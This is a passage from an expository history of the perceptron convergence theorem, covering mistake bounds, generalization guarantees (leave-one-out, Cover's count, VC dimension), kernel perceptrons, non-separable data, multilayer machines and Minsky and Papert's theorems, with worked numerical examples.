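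*Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same perpendicular vectors to prove a lower bound on the number of steps. The bound applies to methods whose weights are always the starting weights plus some combination of the examples seen so far. Such a method cannot separate the data before it has seen nearly all the vectors, because a vector it has not seen still has a sum of zero. With enough examples, it needs at least 1/(2γ²) steps. The result is simple enough to be an exercise in a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David.

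A method with more access to the data can take fewer steps. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, first consider deterministic algorithms that compute the sums for all the examples at each step but fetch only one example. These need on the order of 1/γ² steps, so the perceptron is as good as any of them, up to a constant factor. If each step can also produce a weighted combination of all the examples, the lower bound falls to about γ^(−2/3) steps, and algorithms by Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford achieve this, apart from logarithmic factors. For a margin of 0.001, 1/γ² is a million and γ^(−2/3) is 100.

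### What the bound depends on

For fixed R and γ, the bound does not depend on the number of inputs, which makes the theorem useful in other proofs. For example, *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026), on learning a type of logical circuit, applies the perceptron to a list of features and relies on the bound not growing with the length of the list.

The number of inputs can still affect R and γ. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, the examples include every combination, and the label equals the first input. The margin is 1, but the squared length of each example is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000, compared with 1 if the 999 irrelevant inputs were removed. The extra input that replaces the threshold has a similar but small effect, since it adds 1 to R², as *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) notes. Checking each example also takes longer with more inputs,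 even if the number of corrections stays the same.

The order of the examples does not matter either, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing the current weights. The proof's two inequalities apply to one correction at a time, and they hold whichever example comes next.

The bound's weakness is that it depends on the margin, which nobody knows in advance. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, used a computer proof checker to verify that the perceptron program stops after finitely many steps if and only if the data are linearly separable. The program never uses R or γ, but a user watching it run cannot tell whether the margin is small or the data are not separable. After N corrections, the user can conclude only that the margin, if there is one, is no larger than R/√N.

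The margin can be extremely small even when the data look simple. Consider 20 examples with 20 inputs each, again multiplied by their labels. Each example has a 1 in its own position, −1 in every earlier position and 0 in every later one. With three inputs, the examples would be (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1). The weights classify every example correctly only if the first weight is positive and each later weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. The rule starts with all weights at zero and changes them only by whole numbers, so the final weights must be at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 524,288.

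The rule needs hundreds of billions of corrections to reach a solution. Let w* be the vector (1, 2, 4, …, 524288), which a person could find by hand in a minute. For each of the 20 examples, w* · z is exactly 1, so each correction adds exactly 1 to w* · w. At the end, every weight is at least as large as the corresponding number in w*, so w* · w is at least 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁹. This sum is about 367 billion, and the rule must make at least that many corrections. The theorem's limit is 20 times higher, about 7.3 trillion.

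For such data, Kornowski and Shamir describe a family of faster algorithms that rescale the problem as they run. The number of steps grows only logarithmically in 1/γ, but it also grows with the number of inputs or examples, neither of which affects the perceptron's bound.

### The link to stochastic gradient descent

The perceptron rule is also an early case of stochastic gradient descent, the form of gradient descent in which each step uses only one or a few examples. The aim is to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer is. For the perceptron rule, the loss is

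max{0, −w · z}

If the answer is right, the loss is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights, so the method doesn't change them. If the answer is wrong, the loss is the absolute value of the sum, and it falls fastest when the weights move in the direction of z. With a step size of 1, the method adds z to the weights, as the perceptron rule does. When the sum is exactly zero, the loss has a kink and no single slope, so the method has to use the slope from the side where the answer is wrong.

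Zhang and colleagues describe the perceptron as stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 1. If the weights start at zero, any other fixed step size would lead to the same mistakes. Doubling the step size, for example, doubles all the weights at every stage and leaves the sign of every sum unchanged.

But the loss does not explain why the rule works. Weights of zero already have the lowest possible loss, zero, on every example, but they classify nothing. In the second worked example, the total loss starts at 0, rises to 0.99 after the first correction and returns to 0 after the second. Standard analyses of gradient descent require steps small enough that the loss falls every time. The perceptron violates this requirement, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a method may have to violate it to separate the data in the fewest possible steps. Orabona notes in *Online Learning* that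 the perceptron has guarantees in terms of a family of losses, none of which it uses in its corrections, so it is more than gradient descent on one of them.

Some textbooks use the name "perceptron" for a slightly different rule. The version in Hardt and Recht corrects the weights whenever w · z is less than 1, so it also corrects right answers that are too close to the boundary. This is stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss,

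max{0, 1 − w · z}

which is zero only when w · z is at least 1. Weights of zero now have a loss of 1 on every example, so they no longer count as a solution. The proof is Novikoff's with θ equal to 1, and the limit is (2 + R²)/γ² corrections.

The hinge-loss version can make many more corrections than the plain rule. On the examples (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the plain rule stopped at the weights (0, 0.2) after two corrections, with both sums at 0.02. The hinge-loss version has to raise both sums to 1, so the second weight must reach 10. If it takes the examples in turn, each pair of corrections adds only 0.2 to that weight, so it makes 100 corrections. The upper limit for this version is 301 corrections. Both rules end with the same boundary, because (0, 0.2) and (0, 10) define the same line.

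As Hardt and Recht explain, the requirement that w · z be at least 1 has little effect on its own, since any separating weights can be scaled up to satisfy it. It matters when the loss also penalizes large weights, because the method must then meet the requirement with weights as small as possible, which favours boundaries with a large margin. Minimizing the hinge loss with this penalty gives the support vector machine, a later and widely used linear classifier. In the correction rule, the penalty shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The proof of the mistake bound does not cover this shrinking, because the weights can lose some of their progress in the good direction.

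Zhang and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step. They used the logistic loss, which is smooth and similar to the hinge loss, and made the steps larger as the loss fell. If no example is longer than 1, the method can separate the data within 1/γ² steps, the same as the perceptron's bound, although the loss may rise and fall along the way. They also proved a version for certain two-layer networks, but only for linearly separable data.

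## Proving that a classifier will work on new data, 1963–1974

The perceptron rule can perfectly separate even the 100 people in the first section whose labels came from coin tosses, so convergence on the training examples does not by itself show that a classifier will work on new ones. A guarantee needs the usual assumption that all the examples come independently from the same source, and also a reason to think that the classifier did not fit the training examples by luck.

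Between 1963 and 1974, researchers worked out two reasons to expect a classifier to work on new data. One is that the perceptron made few corrections compared with the number of examples. The other is that the family of classifiers is too limited to fit most sets of labels.

Much of this work took place at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular subject in the 1960s (Bottou, 2013, *In hindsight*). Two of its researchers, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, submitted their first paper on the perceptron, *On a Class of Perceptrons*, in February 1963, and it was published in 1964. They proposed machines that learn by a different method from Rosenblatt's and compared them with their own theory of pattern recognition, which they called the method of generalized portraits.

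### The leave-one-out bound

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book, *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, contains a short proof that the perceptron works on new data. Hardt and Recht think the argument is probably about ten years older than the book.

Suppose n training examples and one new example come independently from the same source, and some linear boundary separates everything the source produces. The perceptron cycles through the training examples in a fixed order until it completes a pass without a correction. We want to find the probability that the final weights misclassify the new example.

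Adding the new example to the n training examples gives n + 1 examples from the same source, so nothing distinguishes the new one from the rest. We could just as well have held back the third example or the tenth, trained on the remaining n, and tested on the one held back. Each of these n + 1 experiments has the same probability of ending in an error, so that probability equals the expected fraction that end in an error.

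If the perceptron runs on all n + 1 examples and never makes a correction on the tenth, then deleting the tenth and starting again takes the weights through the same changes to the same final values. Those values classify all n + 1 examples correctly, so holding back the tenth cannot lead to an error. The same is true of every other example that never caused a correction.

The only examples that can lead to an error are those that did cause a correction, and the mistake bound limits their number to R²/γ². If E stands for the average over all the samples we might have drawn, then

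probability of error on a new example ≤ E[R²/γ²] / (n + 1)

where R and γ are the length of the longest example and the margin for all n + 1 examples together.

We can check the argument by hand on the six points on graph paper. When the positive points came first, the rule made corrections on every point except (4, 4), so by the argument, at most five of the six experiments can end in an error. If we hold back each point in turn and train on the other five, the three experiments for (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 1) end in an error. Each of these points lies exactly on the boundary that the other five produce, which counts as a mistake. They are also the three points closest to the best possible line.

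The version in Hardt and Recht is for the perceptron that also corrects right answers when y(w · x) is less than 1. They write D for the length of the longest example, and their bound is

E[(2 + D²)/γ²] / (n + 1)

If no example is longer than 1 and the margin is always at least 0.1, (2 + D²)/γ² is at most 3/0.01 = 300. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, 300/(n + 1) must be at most 0.01, which takes about 30,000 examples. Halving the margin quadruples this number. The plain rule needs only about 10,000 examples, because its limit on corrections is 100 instead of 300. But Hardt and Recht's bound uses a broader definition of error, which includes right answers on new examples when the sum is too close to zero.

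For the 100 people with coin-toss labels, the error on a new person is 50% whatever the perceptron does. By the bound, the perceptron must therefore, on average, make corrections on at least half of any 101 such people. Training on random labels and training on labels with a clear pattern and a large margin both end with zero training error, but corrections soon become rare only in the second case.

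*On the Perceptron's Compression* (2018) presents the same idea as a form of data compression. Examples that never caused a correction have no effect, so we could throw them away, rerun the perceptron on the rest and get the same classifier. With a margin of 0.1 and examples no longer than 1, at most 100 examples out of a million determine the result. The others, at least 999,900, serve as a kind of test set, and the classifier classifies all of them correctly.

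### From an average to a high probability

The 1974 bound applies to the error averaged over training sets. An average error of 1% could mean that every training set gives an error of 1%, or that one training set in 50 gives an error of 50% and the others give none. Someone with only one training set would like to rule out the second case.

The mistake bound also applies to the weights used during training, not specifically to the final weights. The foreword to *Online Learning*, by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, mentions online-to-batch conversion, a general technique that turns bounds on mistakes in a sequence into guarantees about new data. On the perceptron's first pass, each example is new when it arrives, so the chance of a mistake on it is the risk of the current weights. The number of mistakes is at most R²/γ², so over n examples the average risk of the weights used is at most R²/(γ²n). Stopping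 at a random point in the pass gives a classifier that meets this bound on average. A more complicated procedure, published by Nick Littlestone in 1989, keeps all the intermediate classifiers and uses held-out examples to select a good one, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Hanneke and Kontorovich proved the corresponding result for the final weights only in 2020, in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*. If the perceptron runs until it completes a pass without mistakes, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most a constant times

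(R²/γ² + log(1/δ)) / n

Because of the logarithm, going from 99% to 99.99% certainty only doubles the second term. No learning method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, unless the number of inputs is small compared with R²/γ². The same bound was proved for the support vector machine, which settled a question open since the 1974 book.

The leave-one-out proof needs the assumption of a common source only when the held-back example stands in for a new one. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) makes this explicit for the boundary with the largest margin. Holding back each example in turn produces at most R²/γ² errors on any separable list, wherever the list came from, and anyone with enough computing time could check this. A claim about future data needs a further assumption, and Raginsky and Recht argue that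 nobody can verify the usual one, even in principle.

### Cover's count of separable labellings

The other route to a guarantee starts from the geometric question of how many of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points with +1 and −1 a linear classifier can produce. Thomas Cover gave the answer in a 1964 report for the Stanford Research Institute, where Novikoff had written up his convergence proof, and then in a journal paper in 1965.

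Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, assumes that the points are in general position, which for points in the plane means that no three lie on a line. If the classifier has d weights, counting the threshold as one of them, the number of separable labellings is

C(N, d) = 2 [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

Here "N−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1. A line in the plane has three weights, so for four points the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings.

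Which two labellings are missing depends on how the points lie. If they are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The missing labellings make one pair positive and the other negative, and for a square they are the parity function and its opposite. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, so the missing labellings are the one where only the inner point is positive and the one where only the inner point is negative.

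Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose we add a fifth point to the four. Each of the 14 separable labellings extends to at least one separable labelling of all five points. It extends to two if some separating line can pass through the new point, because we can then move the line very slightly to put the point on either side. To count these cases, rotate a line through the new point by a full turn. It passes over each of the other four points twice, so it produces eight labellings of them. Five points therefore have 14 + 8 = 22 separable labellings out of 32. In general,

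C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

because making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one weight's worth of freedom. Repeating this step leads to the formula.

Cover credited the basic count to others. He traced the method of proof to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli and listed several people who had recently applied it to linear classifiers, including R. D. Joseph, who had helped Rosenblatt with the convergence theorem.

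With N points and d weights, every labelling is separable up to N = d, and exactly half are at N = 2d. When there are many weights, the separable fraction falls abruptly around N = 2d. If a classifier has 100 weights and coin tosses decide the labels, the chance that the points are separable is above 99.99% for 150 points, 50% for 200 and below 0.1% for 250. Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two patterns per weight, which confirmed what others at Stanford had found by experiment.

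The capacity gives a rough test of whether a perfect fit could be luck. A classifier with 1,000 weights can almost certainly separate 1,500 examples even if their labels are random, so doing so is unremarkable. If it separates 3,000, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and the labels must be related to the inputs.

The training examples may not settle the answer for a new point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some separating boundaries put it on one side and some on the other. With four training points in the plane, a fifth is ambiguous for 8 of the 14 separable labellings. For classifiers with many weights, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are two examples per weight. After that the share falls slowly, to about 1 in 9 at ten examples per weight. These figures are for labellings chosen at random from the separable ones. As Cover pointed out, they don't account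 for the tendency of examples of the same class to cluster, or for training methods that place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes, both of which help in practice.

### Uniform convergence and the VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this kind of counting to prove a guarantee about new data. They had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968, and published the full proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). The papers are about probability in general, but Bottou points out that the 1968 note already describes such a result as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

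Some classifiers divide the plane with a line. If we choose one line before seeing any data, 500 examples are enough to estimate its risk to within ten percentage points, with 95% probability. This reasoning fails if we choose the line because it does well on those 500 examples, since some of the infinitely many lines may do well by luck. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between training error and risk for any line shrinks toward zero as the number of examples grows. With enough examples, training error is then close to risk however we chose the line.

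If there were only 1,000 candidate lines, it would be easy to prove that a misleading training error is unlikely. If each line has a one-in-a-million chance of having one, adding the chances shows that the chance of any line having one is at most one in a thousand. For an infinite family of lines, this sum gives no useful limit. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the training examples with a second, imaginary sample of the same size.

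Let l be the number of training examples and ε the gap we want to rule out. Suppose some line's training error differs from its risk by more than ε. If l is at least 2/ε², the line's error on the second sample is within ε/2 of its risk at least half the time. When that happens, its errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. The probability of a large gap between training error and risk is therefore at most twice the probability of a gap of at least ε/2 between the two samples.

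This removes the risk from the problem and leaves only 2l points. Two lines that label these points the same way make the same errors on them, so we can treat the two lines as one. By Cover's formula, lines can label r points in at most r² − r + 2 ways. For 1,000 points, this is 999,002, while the number of possible labellings has 302 digits. Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined a family's growth function, m(r), as the largest number of labellings the family can produce on r points.

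Finally, shuffle the 2l examples and deal them into two halves at random. For any one labelling, the errors will probably be divided almost evenly, and the chance that the two error rates differ by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−ε²l/8). Multiplying by the number of labellings, and by 2 for the step from risk to the second sample, gives

probability that any line's gap exceeds ε ≤ 4 m(2l) e^(−ε²l/8)

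For lines in the plane and a gap of ten percentage points, the bound falls to 5% at about 20,500 examples, 41 times as many as for one line chosen in advance. Doubling the number of examples to 41,000 quadruples the number of labellings to allow for, but it shrinks the exponential factor so much that the bound falls below two in a trillion.

The proof works for any family whose growth function increases more slowly than the exponential factor shrinks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that either a family can label some set of r points in all 2ʳ ways for every r, or its growth function is at most rⁿ + 1, where n is the smallest number for which the family cannot label any set of n points in all 2ⁿ ways. For lines in the plane, n is 4, because lines can label any three points in all eight ways if the points are not on a line, but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

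The largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way is now called its VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, although the term does not appear in the 1968 note. The VC dimension is 3 for lines in the plane and d for linear classifiers with d weights, including the threshold. Cover's capacity is twice this because it requires only half of the labellings to be separable. In 1972 Norbert Sauer published the best possible upper bound on the growth function. He had heard the question from the mathematician Paul Erdős and did not know where it came from.

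An example in the 1971 paper shows what goes wrong when the VC dimension is infinite. The family consists of all open sets on the interval from 0 to 1, including sets of many separate pieces. For any training sample, it contains a classifier that outputs +1 within a tiny distance of each positive example and −1 everywhere else. This classifier memorizes the sample, so its training error is zero, but it outputs −1 for almost every new example, however large the sample.

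### What each guarantee covers

The leave-one-out bound applies only to the perceptron rule, run until it stops on separable data. Uniform convergence applies to every classifier in the family, whether the user finds it by the perceptron rule, by trial and error or by guessing, and however often they look at the training examples. It also does not require separable data. If the best line gets 8% of the training examples wrong, the uniform convergence bound limits how far its risk can be from 8%.

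This generality requires more examples. For lines in the plane, the 1971 inequality requires about 2.8 million to limit the gap to one percentage point with 95% probability. Most of the increase comes from allowing for classifiers with many errors, whose error rates are harder to estimate. Classifiers with no training errors require far fewer examples because, as *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* explains, standard VC theory gives them a risk that falls almost in proportion to 1/n.

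Another difference is that the leave-one-out bound gets worse as the margin shrinks, regardless of the number of weights, while the VC bound gets worse as the number of weights grows, regardless of the margin. This dependence on the number of weights would later make such VC bounds useless for deep networks. The VC bound can be better for a line in the plane, which has only three weights but may have a tiny margin. The leave-one-out bound can be better for a classifier with a million weights, which may have a large margin.

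According to Hardt and Recht, Vapnik and Chervonenkis must have abandoned the leave-one-out argument in favour of the VC dimension by the 1970s. They probably did so because uniform convergence applies more widely. Other researchers have since combined the two ideas. *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* (2026) bounds the leave-one-out error using the number of different prediction patterns that a family can produce on the sample, and conjectures that a quantity related to the VC dimension could replace that number.

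### Curved boundaries

Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), also working in Moscow, extended the perceptron to curved boundaries in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*. Their method is now known as the kernel perceptron.

If the perceptron's weights start at zero, they are always a sum of the examples that caused corrections, each multiplied by its label. The weighted sum for a new instance x is therefore

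w · x = y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + …

with one term for each correction. The formula uses the instances only through dot products. The method replaces each dot product with another function K(xᵢ, x), which measures how similar two instances are. We can think of each corrected example as an electric charge, positive or negative according to its label, and of the classifier as adding up the potentials of all the charges at the point x.

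Parity with two inputs, which no line can separate, makes a good test. Let K(a, b) = (1 + a · b)². For two of the four corners, K is 9 if they are the same corner and 1 if they are different. The rule takes the positive corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) first, then the negative corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1):

| Correction | Corner | Label | Sum before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
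| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | +1 | −1 |

After the fourth correction, on the second pass, every corner is on the correct side. The four terms add up to 8x₁x₂, which is 8 times the parity function. The boundary consists of the two coordinate axes.

The convergence theorem still applies because the new rule is an ordinary perceptron in disguise. Multiplying out (1 + a · b)² shows that it equals the dot product of two longer lists, in which each instance (x₁, x₂) has become

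(1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

The corners are linearly separable in these six dimensions. Each has a squared length of 9 and the margin is √2, so the number of corrections can't exceed 9/2. That allows at most four, which is the number the rule made. Aizerman and colleagues showed that Rosenblatt's perceptron is a special case of their method, so their convergence theorems also cover it.

Cover independently treated curved boundaries the same way, as flat boundaries in a space with more measurements, and extended the count to them. Capacity depends on the number of coefficients. For images of 400 points, a boundary that uses all products of pairs of points has 80,601 coefficients, so its capacity is about 161,000 images. The kernel perceptron never has to write out these coefficients. For each past correction, it computes one dot product of 400 numbers, adds 1 and squares the result,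 so predictions become slower as corrections accumulate.

The leave-one-out bound also holds when length and margin are measured in the larger space, but the extra flexibility may still require many examples. Suppose that each image point is +1 or −1, that all images are equally likely, and that the label is the parity of two particular points out of the 400. The squared length of every example is 401², or 160,801, while the margin is at most about √2 once the sample is large. The limit on corrections is therefore about 80,400, almost the same as the number of coefficients, and guaranteeing 1% error takes about eight million images. A handful of images could have been enough if the designer had known which two points to multiply.

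## What the theorem did not cover, and the dispute over Minsky and Papert's book

The convergence theorem gives no guarantee when the examples are not linearly separable, and it covers only one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers knew about both gaps by the early 1960s. They soon worked out what the perceptron rule does on non-separable data, but none of the leading groups found a reliable way to train a second layer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then showed that even where the theorem applies, the number of corrections, though finite, can be impractically large.

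### Data that no boundary separates

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. If +1 stands for on and −1 for off, it is the opposite of the two-input parity function, so no line separates its positive cases from its negative ones. Suppose the perceptron rule starts with all weights at zero and has a constant third input of 1 in place of a threshold:

| Correction | Inputs | Label | Sum before | Weights after | Cases then correct |
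|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | +1 | 0 | (1, −1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | +1 | −1 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | 3 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

After four corrections the weights are back at zero, and the rule repeats the same corrections forever. No line can classify more than three of the four cases correctly. The rule reaches such a line on every pass but changes it at the next step, so the result depends on when someone stops the machine.

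On separable data, the weights never return to an earlier value, because each correction moves them further in the direction of the separating vector u. So if the weights do repeat, the data are not separable.

The second step of the convergence proof does not need separability, so it still limits the length of the weight vector to R√M after M corrections. For exclusive-or, this bound is about 1,732 after a million corrections, but the actual length never exceeds 2. The perceptron cycling theorem, as stated in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026), generalizes this result. The length never exceeds its starting value plus a constant that depends only on the examples, whatever order they come in. The corrections must therefore almost cancel out in the long run.

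Bounded weights must eventually cycle if the inputs are whole numbers, the weights start at zero and the rule takes the examples in a fixed rotation. Only finitely many whole-number weight vectors fit within the bound, so the rule must come back to the same weights at the same point in the list. With other inputs or a changing order, the weights may stay within the bound without ever cycling.

Nils Nilsson and Terry Beyer conjectured that the weights stay bounded, and the statistician Bradley Efron proved it in 1964. Minsky and Papert gave a proof in their 1969 book, but according to *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016), it had a gap, which H. D. Block and S. A. Levin repaired in 1970. Their proof works up from low dimensions to higher ones and is much harder than Novikoff's two-page proof. The result is also weaker than Novikoff's, since bounded weights can still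 classify badly.

### The Widrow–Hoff rule

In 1960 the Stanford engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule that does settle on non-separable data. They used it to train the Adaline (short for "adaptive linear neuron"), a linear classifier the size of a small suitcase. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with Widrow and other pioneers, describes the machine and the rule.

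The perceptron rule looks only at the sign of the weighted sum. The Widrow–Hoff rule compares the sum itself with the label, +1 or −1, and corrects the weights in proportion to the difference:

w ← w + η(y − w · x)x

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps. If the label is +1 and the sum is 0.4, the rule raises the sum toward 1. If the sum is 3, the rule lowers it toward 1, even though the answer is already right. This is stochastic gradient descent on the squared difference, (y − w · x)². With small steps, the weights settle close to values that minimize the average squared difference. Such values exist for any data. For exclusive-or they are all zero, so the weights settle near zero and the resulting classifier is useless.

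On separable data, the Widrow–Hoff rule can settle on a boundary that makes mistakes. Suppose there is one input besides the constant, with negative examples at 1 and 2 and positive examples at 3 and 10, and the targets are −1 and 1. Any threshold between 2 and 3 separates them. The weights with the smallest squared error give the sum 0.2x − 0.8, which is −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.2 at the four points. The boundary is therefore at 4, which misclassifies the example at 3. The total squared error is 2.0, while every formula that separates the points has a total above 2.1. The example at 10 causes the mistake, because a steeper formula that got the example at 3 right would overshoot the target further at 10.

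Widrow and Rosenblatt also coded the inputs differently, as +1 and −1 in the Adaline and as 1 and 0 in the perceptron. In a paper in Rosenblatt (1963), *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, Carl Kesler and George Nagy proved that a unit can solve the same problems with either coding, as long as its threshold is adjustable. The coding did affect speed when they ran the perceptron's error-correction procedure on 65,536 small problems, of which 3,186 had a solution. The +1 and −1 coding took 58% as many passes as the other when four of the five inputs were on, but 20% more when only one was on.

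### Machines with more than one layer

A network with one hidden unit can compute exclusive-or. Each input is 1 or 0, and the hidden unit switches on only when both are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 0.5. The totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

A hidden unit is hard to train because the perceptron rule corrects a unit according to whether its answer was right, and the examples give the right answer only for the output. When the output is wrong, the fault may lie in the hidden unit, the output weights or both. J. K. Hawkins pointed out in a 1961 review that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. The Mark I avoided the problem by leaving its first layer of connections fixed and random.

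Rosenblatt wanted a second layer of association units because the simple perceptron measures similarity by overlap. A square on the left of the image and a square on the right share no points, so learning to recognize one doesn't help it recognize the other. He called the new design a four-layer perceptron, counting the sensors and response units as layers. Association units that detect the same feature in different places would come to activate a common unit in the next layer.

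Block, B. W. Knight and Rosenblatt published an analysis of this machine in 1962. It first received a "preconditioning" sequence of pictures, during which the connections between the two association layers grew with use and otherwise decayed. The three predicted that these connections would approach a steady state. Several readers objected that the argument was not rigorous if the pictures came in random order, and some thought the conclusion was false. They argued that a disruptive run of pictures would eventually occur and knock the machine out of its steady state.

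Rosenblatt proposed a weaker claim and asked Harry Kesten to prove it. Kesten proved that if the pictures follow one another quickly enough, the machine's state at any chosen time will very probably be close to the prediction. He had to assume that units respond gradually to their inputs instead of switching on abruptly at a threshold. The theorem answers the objection, but it describes only the values the connection strengths take. Unlike the convergence theorem for a single layer, it does not guarantee that the machine will then classify pictures correctly.

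Widrow's group built machines called Madalines, from "many Adalines", in which a fixed device output the majority vote of several Adalines. Suppose the right answer is +1, but three of five Adalines output −1. Changing one of those three outputs is enough to correct the majority, so the training procedure adjusted the Adaline whose sum was closest to changing sign. Widrow's student W. C. Ridgway found in 1962 that this procedure usually reached a solution if the machine was capable of one. It required knowing in advance how the last layer combined the votes.

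Widrow also tried Madalines with two adjustable layers. The procedure changed as few first-layer units as possible, and changed the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes produced the right output. He reported in 1962 that it worked well in experiments, some on a machine with just three Adalines feeding a fourth. But the work produced no general rule, and Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

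Minos, which Charles Rosen and colleagues built at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), was the largest of these early machines. It had 6,600 adjustable weights made from magnetic cores. A hundred lenses projected copies of the input picture through masks that picked out features. The resulting 100 signals went to 66 trainable units, and a fixed layer combined the units' outputs.

In one test, Minos had to learn 75 slides of military map symbols in 15 categories. After 75 passes it was still making about five errors per pass, and the researchers stopped because the projector broke down. These errors were on the training slides, so the test did not measure how Minos would do on new ones. Nilsson, who worked on the project, wrote in 1965 that there were no efficient rules for training all the layers of such a machine.

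### Minsky and Papert's theorems

Minsky at first doubted the convergence theorem, and later said he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. The theorem shows only that a perceptron can learn whatever its units allow it to represent. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, observed that the large literature on perceptrons contained almost nothing about which geometric properties a perceptron can represent.

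Minsky and Papert's perceptron resembles the Mark I. Each association unit switches on or off depending on some of the points in a black-and-white picture, and the output is a weighted vote of the units. If a unit can use every point, it can compute the answer by itself, and the problem becomes trivial. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points the units need. The order of a property is the smallest k such that a weighted vote can compute it when no unit uses more than k points.

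Exclusive-or has order 2. Whether a figure is convex has order at most 3, because a figure is not convex if the midpoint of two of its points lies outside it, and a unit can check one such set of three points. Recognizing the outline of a circle takes order 4. Combining two properties can produce one of much higher order. Whether a picture has more black points in region A than in region C has order 1, and so does whether it has more in B than in C, but the order of whether both are true grows without limit as the regions get larger.

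To compute parity, which is whether the number of black points in a picture is odd, a perceptron needs at least one unit that depends on every point. The proof first replaces the units with masks, which switch on when every point in a certain set is black. This works because any unit that depends on k points is a weighted sum of masks on k points or fewer. Rearranging the points does not change the parity, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements, which gives all masks of the same size the same weight.

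A picture with n black points switches on n masks of size 1, n(n − 1)/2 masks of size 2, and so on. So if no mask covers more than k points, the vote is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. The vote has to be above the threshold when n is odd and below it when n is even, so it must cross the threshold at every step as n goes from 0 to the total number of points. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must equal the total number of points.

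To compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd or even) for every 20 by 20 picture, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to all 400 points. The Mark I's association units had at most a few dozen connections each, so the machine could not have done this however many units it had.

The theorem about connectedness (whether all the black parts of a figure join up) is more damaging because connectedness seems a natural thing for a vision machine to recognize. The introduction to *Perceptrons* gives a short proof for units that each take input from only a small region. We can follow it with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar.

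If both links go to the top, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is disconnected. Moving either link alone to the bottom connects all three bars. No unit receives input from both ends, so each move raises the vote by an amount that does not depend on the other link, and each is enough to bring it above the threshold. Making both moves must raise the vote even further, so the machine classifies the figure as connected, although the top bar is now separate. The same arithmetic prevents a single unit from computing exclusive-or.

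The result also holds for units that each take input from a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. In a picture with 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares each, where every odd-numbered row is black, the figure is connected only if each of the m even-numbered rows contains a black square. If no unit takes input from more than k points, averaging as before makes the vote a polynomial of degree at most k in the numbers of black squares in the even-numbered rows.

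Let t run from 0 to 2m, and put (t − 1)² black squares in the first of these rows, (t − 3)² in the second, (t − 5)² in the third, and so on. The figure is disconnected when t is odd, because one row is empty, and connected when t is even, because no row is. The vote must therefore cross the threshold 2m times, but it is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. So k is at least m, and we can make m as large as we like by making the picture larger.

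Minsky and Papert put the requirement at many hundreds of points per unit for a picture of 100 by 100 squares that wraps around at the edges. A computer that works one step at a time can settle the question by tracing outlines. In their 1967 paper, they showed that about 27 bits of working memory are enough for 10,000 squares.

### When a finite number is too large

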